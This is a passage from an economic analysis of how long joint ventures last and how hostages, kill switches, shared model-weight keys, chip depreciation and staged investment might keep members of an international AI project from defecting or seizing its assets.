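How long a venture lasts is some evidence of its success. Executives at five of the Dutch companies rated 31 of their ventures, and the rank correlation between rating and length of life was a fairly strong 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Only one venture was meant to be short-lived. However, executives may have given some ventures low ratings because they had ended.

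Joint ventures can also last without satisfying their partners, as happened in China in the 1980s and early 1990s. Beamish's 1993 review of twelve studies, included in Ivey Business School's *Joint Ventures and Alliances Article and Book Chapter Abstracts* (2021), found that joint ventures there had been very stable but that foreign partners were not satisfied with their performance. Many had a fixed term from the beginning. A venture will be recorded as surviving even if an unhappy partner stays because it is bound by a contract or has no other way into the market.

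### Do wholly owned subsidiaries last longer?

A company may also close or sell a foreign business that it owns outright. If joint ventures often end, that is therefore evidence against shared ownership only if similar businesses with one owner last longer.

Hennart and colleagues studied 355 stakes that Japanese companies held in American manufacturers. After allowing for other differences between the businesses, they found that the parent companies were more likely to give up a stake in a joint venture than in a wholly owned subsidiary. The whole difference came from sales, as joint ventures were no more likely to be liquidated. One reason may be that many joint-venture contracts let the partners sell their stakes to each other at set intervals, which makes it easier to find a buyer.

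Researchers usually express such a comparison as a hazard ratio, which is one group's hazard rate divided by the other's. The following figures are invented, but they follow the pattern Hennart and colleagues found.

| | Yearly chance of sale | Yearly chance of liquidation | Sold within ten years | Liquidated within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures | 7% | 3% | 46% | 20% |
| Wholly owned subsidiaries | 2% | 3% | 16% | 24% |

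In this example, the hazard ratio for joint ventures relative to subsidiaries is 3.5 for sale, 1 for liquidation and 2 for the two combined. After ten years, the owners have liquidated a smaller share of the joint ventures than of the subsidiaries, because they sold many joint ventures that might otherwise have closed. Comparing only the final percentages could therefore lead someone to conclude that shared ownership protects a business from closure, although it has no effect on that risk here.

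A much larger study, *Joint Venture Performance Revisited* (2004), found instead that joint ventures and wholly owned subsidiaries had comparable exit rates. It examined 27,974 foreign subsidiaries of Japanese companies around the world, and the joint ventures performed at least as well financially. Both results may be right. Selling a company is relatively easy in the United States, and the extra exits that Hennart and colleagues found were all sales. In countries where the law requires a local partner, a foreign owner may have nobody to sell to and no right to buy out its partner. The smaller study is the better guide to the effect of shared ownership in one open market, but it doesn't establish that joint ventures are fragile everywhere.

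Barkema and Vermeulen's data cover 600 wholly owned subsidiaries as well as the 228 joint ventures, and comparing the two helps explain why some ventures end early. They measured how far each host country's culture differed from that of the Netherlands on five scales, including attitudes to uncertainty and to the long term. Their estimates imply that if a country differed by one standard deviation on every scale, the odds of a joint venture ending in a given year were about 25% higher than in a country with no difference (close to a hazard ratio of 1.25 when the yearly risk is low). The same overall measure had no significant effect on the subsidiaries, despite their much larger number. The difficulty seems to come more from working with a foreign partner than from operating abroad.

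Barkema and colleagues studied how a company's earlier experience affects how long its international joint ventures last. Their data cover 1,493 expansions at home and abroad by 25 Dutch companies, but their survival model includes only the 244 international joint ventures, so it offers no comparison with full ownership. Ventures lasted longer if the Dutch parent had already run its own subsidiaries abroad or joint ventures at home. Earlier international joint ventures did not help on average, perhaps because a company dealing with a new country and a new partner at once finds it hard to learn from either.

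### From companies to states

All of these rates describe companies, so applying them to a project among states is an inference. The biggest obstacle to that inference is that corporate ventures most often end when one partner sells to the other, and a state that joined for its security may not be able to sell. Suppose corporate ventures end at 10% a year and 80% of those endings are sales between partners. If states could not sell and nothing replaced those sales, the rate would fall to 2% a year, and 18% of projects would end within ten years instead of 65%. But the disagreements that lead companies to sell would remain. A dissatisfied state could withdraw, demand new terms, or stay and obstruct the others, and a count of endings would probably include only the withdrawals.

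When a joint venture has more members, we need to distinguish how long the project lasts from how long each state stays in it. If each of EFAI's seven countries had an independent 2% chance of leaving every year, there would be a 76% chance that at least one had left after ten years. The laboratory could continue without that country, in which case the project would count as unstable under a broad definition of instability but not under a narrow one.

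Evidence on ventures with many partners is mixed. Chung and Beamish, whose work Konara and colleagues summarise, found that ventures with more partners were less likely to end as long as their structure had not changed, but more likely to end after a first change. For a shared AI project, the first departure or revision of voting shares might therefore be more dangerous than the years before it. However, a study of 1,335 Japanese ventures by Beamish and Kachra, listed by Ivey Business School, found no significant relationship between the number of partners and performance.

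Findings on unequal partners also conflict. Beamish and Jung found that a difference in size between the parents had no significant effect on the survival of 145 Japanese ventures, but they observed the ventures only in 1996, 1998 and 2000. Meschi and colleagues found that ventures in emerging economies were more likely to end when the partners had unequal financial strength. Both results concern how unequal the partners are, whereas members of a shared AI project may start on acceptable terms and become more unequal over time.

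A survival rate based on past projects among states would be weak evidence, because there have been so few such projects. If three out of ten comparable projects had ended, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 7% to 65%. Even that range assumes the ten are a fair sample. Governments often negotiate for years before they sign, and the projects they expect to go badly may never begin. Historians are also more likely to study long-lived organisations. Beamish noticed a similar selection effect in China, where many intended joint ventures were never implemented. EFAI still needs approval, so it too may never begin.

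## Do reciprocal investments keep partners from leaving?

A partner that would otherwise leave may stay if leaving means losing something it values. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson called such a thing a hostage, which might be a deposit, a specialised factory or a second contract with the same partner. He distinguished commitments, which support a deal, from threats, which one side makes to get its way.

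Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, describes a buyer that wants a part a supplier can make cheaply only with special equipment. Suppose the equipment costs 12 and has no other use, and making the part costs another 20. When ordering, the buyer knows only that the part will be worth between 0 and 100 to it, with every value equally likely. It can cancel once it learns the value. An unprotected supplier must charge 40 to break even, because the buyer will cancel whenever the part is worth less than the price. The buyer gains 18 on average.

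Now suppose the buyer promises to hand over 12 if it cancels. The supplier recovers the cost of its equipment either way, so it can charge 32. The buyer will cancel only if the part is worth less than 20, since accepting it costs 32 and cancelling costs 12. This is efficient because the part costs 20 to make. The buyer's average gain rises to 20, even after subtracting the hostages it loses when it cancels.

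This buyer would offer a hostage voluntarily. By the same logic, the strongest member of a shared AI project might accept limits on itself if that led the others to contribute more.

### When does a hostage work?

Let G be what a party gains by breaking the deal, H the value it places on its hostage, and F the value of the future cooperation it would lose. It stays if

G < H + F.

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) derives the condition without F for parties that deal with each other only once. The table applies the full condition to one partner.

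| Gain from leaving | Hostage | Future cooperation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 0 | Stays |
| 80 | 50 | 0 | Leaves |
| 80 | 50 | 40 | Stays |

In the second row, the partner's own AI programme has made leaving worth 80, so the hostage is now 30 too small. In the third row, the joint project has also become more valuable, so the partner stays, even though the hostage alone would not be enough to keep it. The other partners could ask for a bigger hostage as the partner grows, but a partner that can already leave without a net loss has little reason to give one without something in return. It would be safer to agree at the start on a hostage that grows with the project.

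Hostages also affect how partners divide the gains while they stay together. In the project worth 100, A could get 60 by leaving and B could get 20, so Nash's rule gives A 70. If only A would forfeit 30 by leaving, its outside option falls to 30 and its share to 55. If both would forfeit 30, A gets 70 again, because equal hostages leave the difference between the outside options unchanged. If the US were the only member to post a hostage, it would therefore give up bargaining power as well as some freedom to leave.

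Making it harder to leave can reduce what the partners earn in total. If A could get 85 alone and B could get 20, they would earn 105 by parting but only 100 by staying together. Hostages of 10 each would keep them together at a joint loss of 5, unless they agreed to release each other.

### Precious to the giver, useless to the holder

A holder who can profit from keeping a hostage has a reason to provoke a breach or invent one. For example, a supplier that would keep a large deposit if the buyer breached might withhold information the buyer needs, while obeying the letter of the contract. Williamson advises a king who loves two daughters equally to hand over the ugly one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

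That advice conflicts with the buyer and supplier example, in which the hostage pays for the supplier's wasted equipment. If the hostage were worth nothing to the supplier, the price would have to stay higher. Williamson accepts this. A hostage with no value to the supplier works well for showing that the buyer is reliable, but a supplier who fears a loss also wants compensation. The experiments Raub reviews suggest that compensation strongly affects whether people trust and cooperate.

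A hostage with no resale value can still be used for extortion. Raub takes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a kidnapper wants to free a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can confess to something that would ruin him if it came out. The kidnapper then holds this secret as a hostage, which deters the prisoner from going to the police but could also be used for blackmail.

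In Raub's model, a hostage can also be too large if the giver might lose it without having done anything wrong. Suppose a party would gain 30 by cheating, cooperation is worth 20 to it, and it has a 10% chance of losing the hostage through bad luck even if it behaves. Cheating raises the chance of loss from 10% to 100%, so the hostage must be worth more than about 33 to deter it. But the party won't post one worth more than 200, because the expected loss would then exceed the 20 it gains from cooperating. If the chance of bad luck were 50%, no hostage would work, because it would have to be worth more than 60 to deter cheating and less than 40 for the party to accept it.

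The holder of a hostage must also be willing to carry out the threat. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman describes how King Stephen of England besieged John Marshal's castle and agreed to a truce in return for John's son William as a hostage. John used the truce to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he had the hammer and anvil to make more sons, but Stephen could not bring himself to kill William.

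### Evidence from ventures and suppliers

Kogut (1989), in *The Stability of Joint Ventures*, tested whether reciprocity and long-term relationships help ventures survive, controlling for rivalry that industry structure may create between partners. He combined industry data with a questionnaire and estimated a hazard model. In *Chief Executive*, he reports that among 92 US manufacturing ventures, partners were less likely to dissolve a venture if they had other business agreements with each other. He interprets those agreements as mutual hostages, because dissolving the venture could damage the agreements too.

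Another explanation is that companies that work well together both sign more agreements and have more durable ventures. Kogut attributes stability to familiarity as well as commitment. The result concerns the dissolution of ventures, whereas their purchase depended on market conditions, including the number of competitors. This difference makes sense if a friendly sale leaves the partners' other business intact. EFAI's governments work together in many other European programmes, so they may already have hostages of this kind, but only if the remaining governments would let a departure from the laboratory affect those programmes.

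Japanese carmakers, which often own small stakes in their parts suppliers, provide a more direct test of what hostages do. Ahmadjian and Oxley (2006) argue in *Using Hostages to Support Exchange* that how well a hostage works depends on its value, durability and visibility. A stake in a supplier does well on all three because it carries a strong obligation to help the supplier, is hard to sell and is public. They found that carmakers held stakes in the suppliers that would otherwise have been most vulnerable to the carmakers.

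A slump in car sales from 1992 to 1995 tested whether the carmakers honoured this obligation. Ahmadjian and Oxley's *Vertical Relationships, Hostages, and Supplier Performance in the Japanese Automotive Industry* covers 132 listed suppliers to 11 carmakers from 1984 to 1996, though most of its analysis uses the 92 with complete records. The slump reduced sales only about half as much at suppliers partly owned by a carmaker as at other suppliers. Return on assets fell by almost one percentage point at the other suppliers and by about a tenth of that at the partly owned ones.

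These differences are large for such small stakes. Only eight of the 94 stakes in the data reached the 33.4% that gives an owner a veto over board decisions. Ahmadjian and Oxley compared each supplier with itself over time, so permanent differences between the two groups cannot explain the result. However, the carmakers chose which suppliers to invest in, and they may have protected the ones they most needed to keep.

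Ahmadjian and Oxley expected the partly owned suppliers to have steadier sales in ordinary years too, but these suppliers' sales followed the carmakers' ups and downs more closely than other suppliers' did. The carmakers seem to have used these suppliers to fill gaps and compensated them with technical help, better prices or by speaking to their banks. The hostage seems to have made suppliers willing to be flexible because they expected help in a crisis, rather than fixing the terms of the deal.

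This evidence concerns how a strong company treats a weaker one that depends on it, not how often partners leave. None of the suppliers failed during the period. The most useful lesson for a shared AI project may be that the stronger side made the investment that served as a hostage.

### Kill switches on the data centres

In a note for Forethought, MacAskill proposes giving the leaders of all nine founding members access to kill switches to prevent an American takeover. The following analysis is an inference that applies hostage theory to his proposals.

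A kill switch makes the project's computers a hostage. The US would lose the most if they were destroyed, because it would own the largest share of the project. Destroyed chips are worth nothing to whoever destroys them, so the switch passes Williamson's "ugly princess" test, which requires that a hostage have no value to the party holding it. But the hostage may be too small to keep the US from leaving, because most American computing capacity could lie outside the project. If American officials had already copied the model to private data centres, they would still have it after the project's computers were destroyed. They might also disable the switches in buildings they controlled on American soil.

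The threat to destroy the computers is most credible against a complete takeover. Founders that the US had shut out would lose little more by destroying computers they could no longer use, although they would have to consider how a much stronger US might retaliate. A smaller violation, such as giving the other founders access six months late, is harder to deter because they would have to destroy computers they still expected to use.

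MacAskill does not specify how many founders must agree before a switch works. The choice matters a great deal:

| Founders who must agree | Can one founder destroy the computers alone? | Other founders the US must win over to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 8 |
| 3 | No | 6 |
| 6 | No | 3 |

If one founder is enough to trigger the switch, any of the nine can threaten everyone's investment to win a larger share or settle an unrelated dispute. A founder that still values the project would hurt itself by carrying out the threat, but one that already means to leave might not care. A founder could also trigger the switch by mistake, through a false accusation or because someone had hacked its system. If each founder had an independent 1% chance of doing so each year, there would be about a 60% chance of losing the computers within ten years. Requiring six founders to trigger the switch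 would almost remove the danger from a single member, but the US could then protect itself by buying the support of three others.

MacAskill concedes that the US might refuse the switches. Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a copy of the note with its footnotes, describes a milder scheme that Lukas Finnveden suggested. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own, which leaves much less room for extortion. The scheme also removes most of the hostage, because the US would keep its own chips after a breach and lose only the use of the others'. It therefore works mainly by lowering G, the gain from breaking the deal.

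### Weights that no member can unlock alone

MacAskill also proposes encrypting the model weights and giving each founder a part, so that nobody can use the model unless two-thirds of the founders agree, which would be six out of nine. In the copy with footnotes, he suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method of dividing a secret such as an encryption key.

For example, a secret number, 7, can be shared among three people so that any two can recover it. The line y = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis at 7, and each person gets one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but many lines pass through a single point, so one person alone cannot tell which number is right. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the secret. Requiring six people takes a more complicated curve that needs at least six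 points to determine.

Dividing the weights among the founders lowers the gain from leaving, because a departing member cannot take a working model with it. The other founders only have to refuse to supply their parts, which makes this threat more credible than a kill switch. Any six of the nine founders could unlock the model, so the US would need five others despite holding a majority of the equity, and six others could unlock it without the US. A commenter on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* also sees encrypted parts as a way to limit the spread of the technology, since the original Intelsat shared all its technical information with members.

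Blocking the others takes four of the nine founders, so extortion is difficult at first. But if three have already left, lost their parts or refused to cooperate, each of the remaining six has a veto and can demand something in return for its consent. The project would need a rule for replacing the parts of members that leave, though a majority might misuse it to exclude a member it disliked.

The larger weakness is that the model must run to be useful, and ordinary computers need the weights in readable form to run it. Whoever controls the data centre may therefore be able to copy them after the first authorised use. MacAskill would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the model. Unless special hardware hid the weights from its operators, an American company could hold a complete copy before the project divided them among the founders. The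 protection depends heavily on MacAskill's condition, "if technically feasible".

### Lithography machines as an existing hostage

The US already depends on other founders for some of the equipment its AI industry uses. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. MacAskill suggests threatening to withhold these machines to bring the US into the project, and the same threat could also discourage the US from leaving later.

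A Dutch ban on shipping new chipmaking machines to the US would mainly slow the expansion of American chip factories, which could keep using the machines they have already installed. Refusing spare parts and repairs would hurt sooner. But much of the US supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which would not be a founder. If Taiwanese factories kept their Dutch machines and went on selling to American customers, a ban on shipments to the US would have a limited effect. Even an effective ban might come too late if a breakaway US needed only a year to gain a decisive lead.

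Carrying out the threat would also hurt the Netherlands. ASML would lose sales, and it makes the light sources for these machines in California, so the US could retaliate against the same supply chain. Suppose the Netherlands would lose 10 from a ban, and the protection would be worth 5 to each of the eight smaller founders, including the Netherlands. The protection would be worth 40 to the group, but the Netherlands would lose 5 overall. The other seven would probably have to promise it compensation before the US took the threat seriously.

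The Netherlands could also use its position to demand better terms for itself, even if the US had broken no rule. A supply agreement could reduce this risk by guaranteeing deliveries to members that keep to the treaty and specifying which breaches would stop them. MacAskill lists guaranteed chip supplies among the benefits that might persuade the US to join. He argues that threats against the US might not need to be very credible if the other members ask for little, because the US would still control most of the project. This argument is more convincing before AGI exists than afterwards, when leaving might be worth far more.

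How long this dependence will last is uncertain, because the US could pay for a replacement industry or AI could speed up the necessary research. Suppose a ban would cost the US 80 today, and work on a replacement lowers that by 10 a year. Suppose also that leaving is worth 30 to the US today and 10 more each year. The threat of a ban would then stop being enough to keep the US from leaving after two and a half years, when both figures reached 55. Without the replacement work, it would be enough for five years. A member that starts to develop its own lithography machines therefore weakens the hostage well before the first machine works, and the other founders would have reason to ask for a new hostage while they still had something to withhold.

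## Does fast-ageing computing hardware protect the partner who pays for it?

A host that seizes an AI data centre gets chips that soon become outdated, whereas Chile's copper mines stayed useful for decades. A member that pays for computers on another member's territory may therefore be safer than Kennecott was in Chile, provided no one else can supply the host with newer chips.

### How large a share does the host need?

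The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from the literature. Suppose a data centre produces output worth 100 a year. A host that seizes it keeps everything, but output falls by a fraction d each year because no new chips arrive. A host that honours the deal receives a share s for ever, while the investor keeps output at 100 by replacing old chips. With a discount rate of r, a dollar next year is worth 1/(1 + r) today. Adding up all the years, seizure is worth 100(1 + r)/(r + d) and honouring the deal is worth 100s(1 + r)/r. The host therefore does at least as well by honouring it if

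s ≥ r/(r + d).

Thomas and Worrall's host, by contrast, takes a single year's output. The table shows the smallest share that would satisfy the host here.

| Output lost each year after a seizure | Host discounts at 5% | Host discounts at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (a mine) | 50% | 87.5% |
| 18% (chips that age slowly) | 22% | 66% |
| 35% (chips that age fast) | 12.5% | 50% |

A patient host would want only a quarter as large a share to not seize fast-ageing chips as it would to not seize a mine. The last column is for a host that expects someone to win the AI race soon. Its discount rate is about 35%, which combines ordinary interest of 5% with a 22% chance each year that the race ends and later output stops mattering. That host would want a 50% share even from fast-ageing chips, because it cares little about the years in which they would be old. If it thought that seizing the chips would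 win the race, 50% might not be enough.

The protection also costs the investor money. Suppose the mine and the data centre each cost 150 to build, each unit of lost output costs as much to replace as it did to build, and the investor wants a 5% return on the original 150.

| | Yearly replacement | Yearly return | Most the investor can give the host | Least a patient host will accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
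| Mine | 7.5 | 7.5 | 85 | 50 |
| Fast-ageing chips | 52.5 | 7.5 | 40 | 12.5 |

Both deals are possible, but the one that depends on chips leaves only 27.5 a year to bargain over, compared with 35 for the other. The investor pays the host less, but new chips cost more than that saving. If the host discounts future income at 35%, it wants 50 from the data centre when only 40 is available, so that deal fails.

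All this assumes the host cannot buy replacement chips itself. If it could buy them at the same price, it could seize the data centre, pay the 52.5 a year and keep 47.5, which is more than the investor could offer.

For most countries the assumption looks reasonable at present. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) point out in *The Compute Coalition* that a country hosting a foreign company's data centre still depends on foreign supply chains for hardware, and that a handful of firms control the critical steps in making advanced chips. They expect China, the obvious alternative supplier, to make only 1–2% as many AI chips as the US in 2026. But the investor may not make chips either, in which case it would need the chipmakers, and probably their governments, to refuse to sell to the host.

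Fast-ageing hardware may protect a partner if the host country couldn't buy replacement chips after shutting that partner out. The US could keep buying them. Fast-ageing hardware may therefore protect an American developer that builds in a smaller country, but do almost nothing for smaller members that help pay for data centres in the US.

### How fast do chips lose value?

Chips seldom break. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) cites records from the Delta supercomputer in Illinois, where operators replaced 0.36% of Nvidia's A100 chips a year and 0.82% of its newer H100s. Those rates rest on only six replacements, but at the higher rate about 96% of the chips a host seized would still work after five years. A much-quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from Meta, which counted interruptions to a training run rather than chip replacements, and most memory errors need only a restart.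 In Zeoli's examples, cloud companies retired older chips after seven to nine years, but never because the chips had stopped working.

The rent that a chip can earn falls much faster. Amazon's cloud business charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020. By September 2026 the price was between $1.02 and $1.58, a decline that Zeoli puts at 18% a year. Running the chip costs about $0.40 an hour. If that cost has stayed the same, the income left after paying it has fallen by about 21% a year.

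The rental price of an H100 fell from more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 to $2.75 in mid-September 2026, a decline of roughly 28% a year. In mid-October, the average price in actual transactions was $2.74, but the middle advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Using the advertised price would lower the decline to about 22% a year.

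Rental prices for ageing hardware can also rise. One-year contracts for an H100 reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose 38% in five months as demand exceeded supply. During a shortage like that, a data centre becomes more valuable, as Chile's mines did when copper boomed, which gives the host more reason to seize it. But the host would also risk losing the investor's next delivery, which the shortage makes harder to replace.

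Second-hand prices show the steepest declines. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) collected eBay prices for two Nvidia chips. By March 2026 a V100, released in May 2018, sold for $60, down 99.4%, or about 48% a year. An A100, released two years later, sold for $1,900, down 84.2%, or about 27% a year. A chip's resale price should fall faster than its rental price because the buyer also gets fewer remaining years of use. The rental price is the better guide for a host that intends to run the chips.

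A chip can keep much of its rental value after a newer one is released. On 28 November 2026, Nvidia's B300 rented for $10.85 an hour and the earlier B200 for $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Older chips can also do easier work. Ornn, which sells data on chip prices, argues in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that demand for openly available AI models keeps older chips useful. A host that seized the chips could run such models without the investor's help.

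Of these rates, only the fall in the V100's resale price reaches 35%. A rate that high makes more sense for a host that wants to compete with the leading developers. If the world's stock of AI chips grows by 50% a year, one of the scenarios that Zeoli considers, a seized data centre's share of that stock falls by a third each year. Its share of the world's computing power would fall faster, because newer chips are more powerful. A host that only wanted to sell computing time would face a loss nearer 20%, and by the formula it would need to receive about 20% of the output to have reason not to seize the data centre.

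### Do company accounts overstate chip life?

In their accounts, companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected "useful life". Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, reports that the large technology companies used to assume three or four years for servers and now assume five or six. In early 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some equipment from six years to five because of the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years.

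The investor Michael Burry accuses the industry of overestimating how long its hardware will last, and estimates that this will understate its costs by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Cooper is not persuaded. Two companies may plan to keep the same chip for different periods, and a company that overestimates the period will have to report a loss later. Amazon took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it retired early. The argument continued in November 2026, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said software could keep old hardware productive for longer.

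In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) separates several values that people making this argument tend to confuse, including what a chip earns for its owner, what a buyer would pay for it, and what the same computing power would cost today. A host that seizes chips and runs them gets what they can earn. A chip's book life is a poor measure of those earnings, because the usual accounting method spreads its cost evenly over the years, while the chip earns most of its money early.

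Zeoli gives the example of an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. After running costs, it earns $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third, and would earn about $12,000 in each of the next three. The owner recovers the purchase price before the end of the second year. The owner would therefore lose most from a seizure just after a delivery, and much less two years later.

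*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) also finds that new data centres usually pay for themselves quickly, which offsets their short lives. But an owner recovers its money this way only by selling computing time. The members of a shared AI project would use the chips to train a model, and might see no return until the model was finished.

### Investing in instalments

An investor that has to keep replacing chips can deliver them in batches and stop if the host misbehaves. *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* (Pitchford and Snyder, 2004) shows when this works. In its model, a seller's investment benefits a buyer, and no court can make the buyer pay. In a shared AI project, the seller would be the member that supplies the chips, and the buyer would be the host, which could repay with access to the computers.

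If the seller had to invest everything at once, the buyer would have no reason to pay afterwards, so the seller would invest nothing. But if the seller can invest a little at a time and wait to be repaid before continuing, the buyer may pay to get the next instalment. It will pay if the amount due is no more than the future gains it would lose by refusing.

Pitchford and Snyder give a numerical example, shown here in larger units. A total investment of k produces a benefit of 20√k, so the net gain is largest, at 100, when k is 100. After each round there is a 10% chance that the relationship ends for outside reasons.

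| Round | New investment | Net gain so far if the relationship ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 70 |
| 2 | 11 | 81 |
| 3 | 8 | 86 |
| 4 | 5 | 89 |
| 5 | 4 | 91 |

The two sides make a net gain of 90 on average, although neither can enforce anything. They gain less as the relationship becomes more fragile. If the chance of a breakdown after each round were 50%, the first instalment would shrink from 20 to 6 and the average gain would fall to 50.

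As less remains to be built, the threat to stop loses force, so the instalments get smaller. As in Thomas and Worrall's model, the arrangement also collapses if there is a known last round. A fixed cost of inspecting or restarting the work has a similar effect, because it would eventually exceed what the two sides still had to gain. Pitchford and Snyder also warn that some investments cannot be divided into small pieces.

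Pitchford and Snyder contrast this pattern with Neher's model of venture capital, in which the instalments eventually grow. In Neher's model, the investor's earlier payments build up collateral that it can claim if the entrepreneur leaves. An investor in a foreign data centre cannot claim such collateral in practice if the host controls the building.

Ageing chips seem to suit instalments better than Pitchford and Snyder's example does, though this is an inference. The seller in their example gradually finishes the job, whereas a data centre keeps needing new chips every few years. Each new batch can be as valuable as the one before, so the threat to withhold it does not weaken. This argument fails if members expect one batch to decide the race, because that would be the last round.

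Che and Sákovics (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, model a bargain in which both sides can keep investing until they agree on terms. They find that hold-up need not cause underinvestment if the parties are patient enough. Investment can still fail when one side's share would not cover its costs. In the data-centre example, that happens whenever the host gets more than 40.

Training a leading model may require a very large number of chips at once, which limits how far an investor can split its contribution into small instalments. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the chips, which cost the most, typically arrive at the end of construction, so an investor can wait to see how the host behaves before sending them.

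### The parts of a data centre that last

The chips may be obsolete in a few years, but a host that seized a data centre would also keep the site. The cost shares below come from Bank of America research that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. The lifetimes of the power and cooling systems come from *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), which describes practice at Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer.

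| Part | Share of upfront cost | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and other computing equipment | About 80% | Chips and servers: 3–6 years, or up to 10 with lighter use at the end |
| Building, power and cooling systems | About 20% | Power 25 years, cooling 20 |
| Permits and grid connection | No separate figure | As long as the host allows |

The site is a small part of the project's cost, but it adds disproportionately to the host's temptation to seize the project because it loses value more slowly than the chips. Suppose the chips lose 35% of their value a year and the site 5%, and each contributes to output in proportion to its cost. A patient host then needs 20% of the output to keep to the deal, instead of the 12.5% it would need if the project consisted only of chips. Half of the 20% share is due to the site.

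A site without modern chips produces little, so the host would need another developer to supply them. It might well find one, just as Burkina Faso found other companies interested in its manganese. Developers badly want sites with electricity because building new ones is slow. Getting from project approval to running chips takes about 24 months in the US and 42 in Germany. Delivery of large electrical transformers alone takes more than two years in North America, and sometimes five.

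Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, out of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. By that estimate, a developer that avoided a two-year wait by moving into a seized site would gain about $1.1 billion, and could pay the host a large sum for it. But Rajgopal notes that new chips may need different buildings, power and cooling, so the site may lose value too.

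The members could reduce the danger by having the host pay for the building and the power supply while the others pay for the chips. The host would then already own the parts that last, so a seizure would gain it only the chips, which age quickly. It would still have some leverage, because it could withdraw the project's permits at any time.

### Why model weights follow a different schedule

A member that copies the model weights still has them after the chips that trained them are scrapped. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) treats the trained model as the scarce asset, on the grounds that anyone can rent broadly similar chips. Companies protect that asset by keeping the weights to themselves and charging customers for each use.

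A copy of a model's weights loses value when better models arrive, which may happen before or after the next generation of chips. Newer chips can even make an old copy more useful by making it cheaper to run. A country that had copied the weights could run them on rented computers without seizing anything. The threat to withhold new chips would then do little to stop the country from using that model, though losing access to them would still make it harder to train a successor.

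Know-how can outlast the hardware, because an engineer who has learned to run a large cluster can apply much of that knowledge to the next one and keep learning from it. But the know-how fades without modern hardware to work with, so a host that lost access to new chips would slowly lose some of its skill, while a member with its own supply of chips would not.

How fast chips age is a poor guide to the safety of the whole investment. If a data centre cost 150 and the model trained in it is worth 1,000 to whoever holds a copy, the ageing of the chips protects only the data centre. Encrypting the model's weights or dividing them among the members would do more to protect the model.

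### When the investor withholds the next round

The investor can also exploit the host by threatening to stop supplying chips. Suppose the members agreed that the host would receive 40 of the data centre's yearly output of 100. The investor pays 52.5 for new chips and keeps 7.5, just enough for its 5% return. The host, expecting its 40, borrows to build a grid connection and owes 35 a year on the loan.

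When the next batch of chips falls due, the investor refuses to send it on the old terms. Seizing the data centre would be worth only as much to a patient host as a steady 12.5 a year, because the chips are ageing. Continuing yields 47.5 a year after paying for new chips, so the surplus from continuing is 35. Nash's rule gives the host 12.5 plus half the surplus, or 30. The host now loses 5 a year after its loan payments, but it would do worse by seizing the data centre. With a mine, it could have held out for about 71, because a seized mine keeps producing. The need for new chips reverses Vernon's obsolescing bargain, and the faster the chips age, the weaker the host's bargaining position becomes.

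*The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a similar bargain in the cloud business. Owners rarely move racks of chips after installing them, so when a contract ends, the owner's alternative to renewing it may be to leave the chips switched off. The customer will not pay more than it would cost to produce its own computing. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, got 67% of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft. Its largest customer's share fell to 40% in the first half of 2026, which should leave CoreWeave less exposed to any single renewal. A host could likewise protect itself by having more than one member supply its chips.

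The host could also ask for several years' chips in advance, but that would give it more to seize. Smaller, more frequent deliveries protect the investor but leave the host waiting for each one. Fixing the delivery dates and the host's share in the founding agreement would help only if the members could punish a supplier that ignored those terms.

A member can also withhold investment without breaking its pledge. EFAI's countries plan to contribute computing time for five years, measured in GPU hours. Unless the founding agreement also specifies the chips, an hour on an old chip would count as much as an hour on a new one. If the value of an hour on the same chip fell by 18% a year, an hour in the fifth year would be worth about 45% as much as one in the first. A government that lost interest in EFAI could therefore stop upgrading its computers and still deliver every hour it had pledged.

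## Why do countries leave joint fighter programmes?

Joint fighter programmes are a closer precedent for a shared AI project than corporate joint ventures. Governments pay for the aircraft, keep much of the technology secret and depend on one or two national firms to build them. Development costs so much that most countries want partners, but a few could manage alone. A government can't easily sell its place in such a programme, so these programmes show what dissatisfied states do when a buyout isn't available. France and Germany, both founders of EFAI, gave up on building a fighter together six months before they launched the laboratory.

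### The Future Combat Air System

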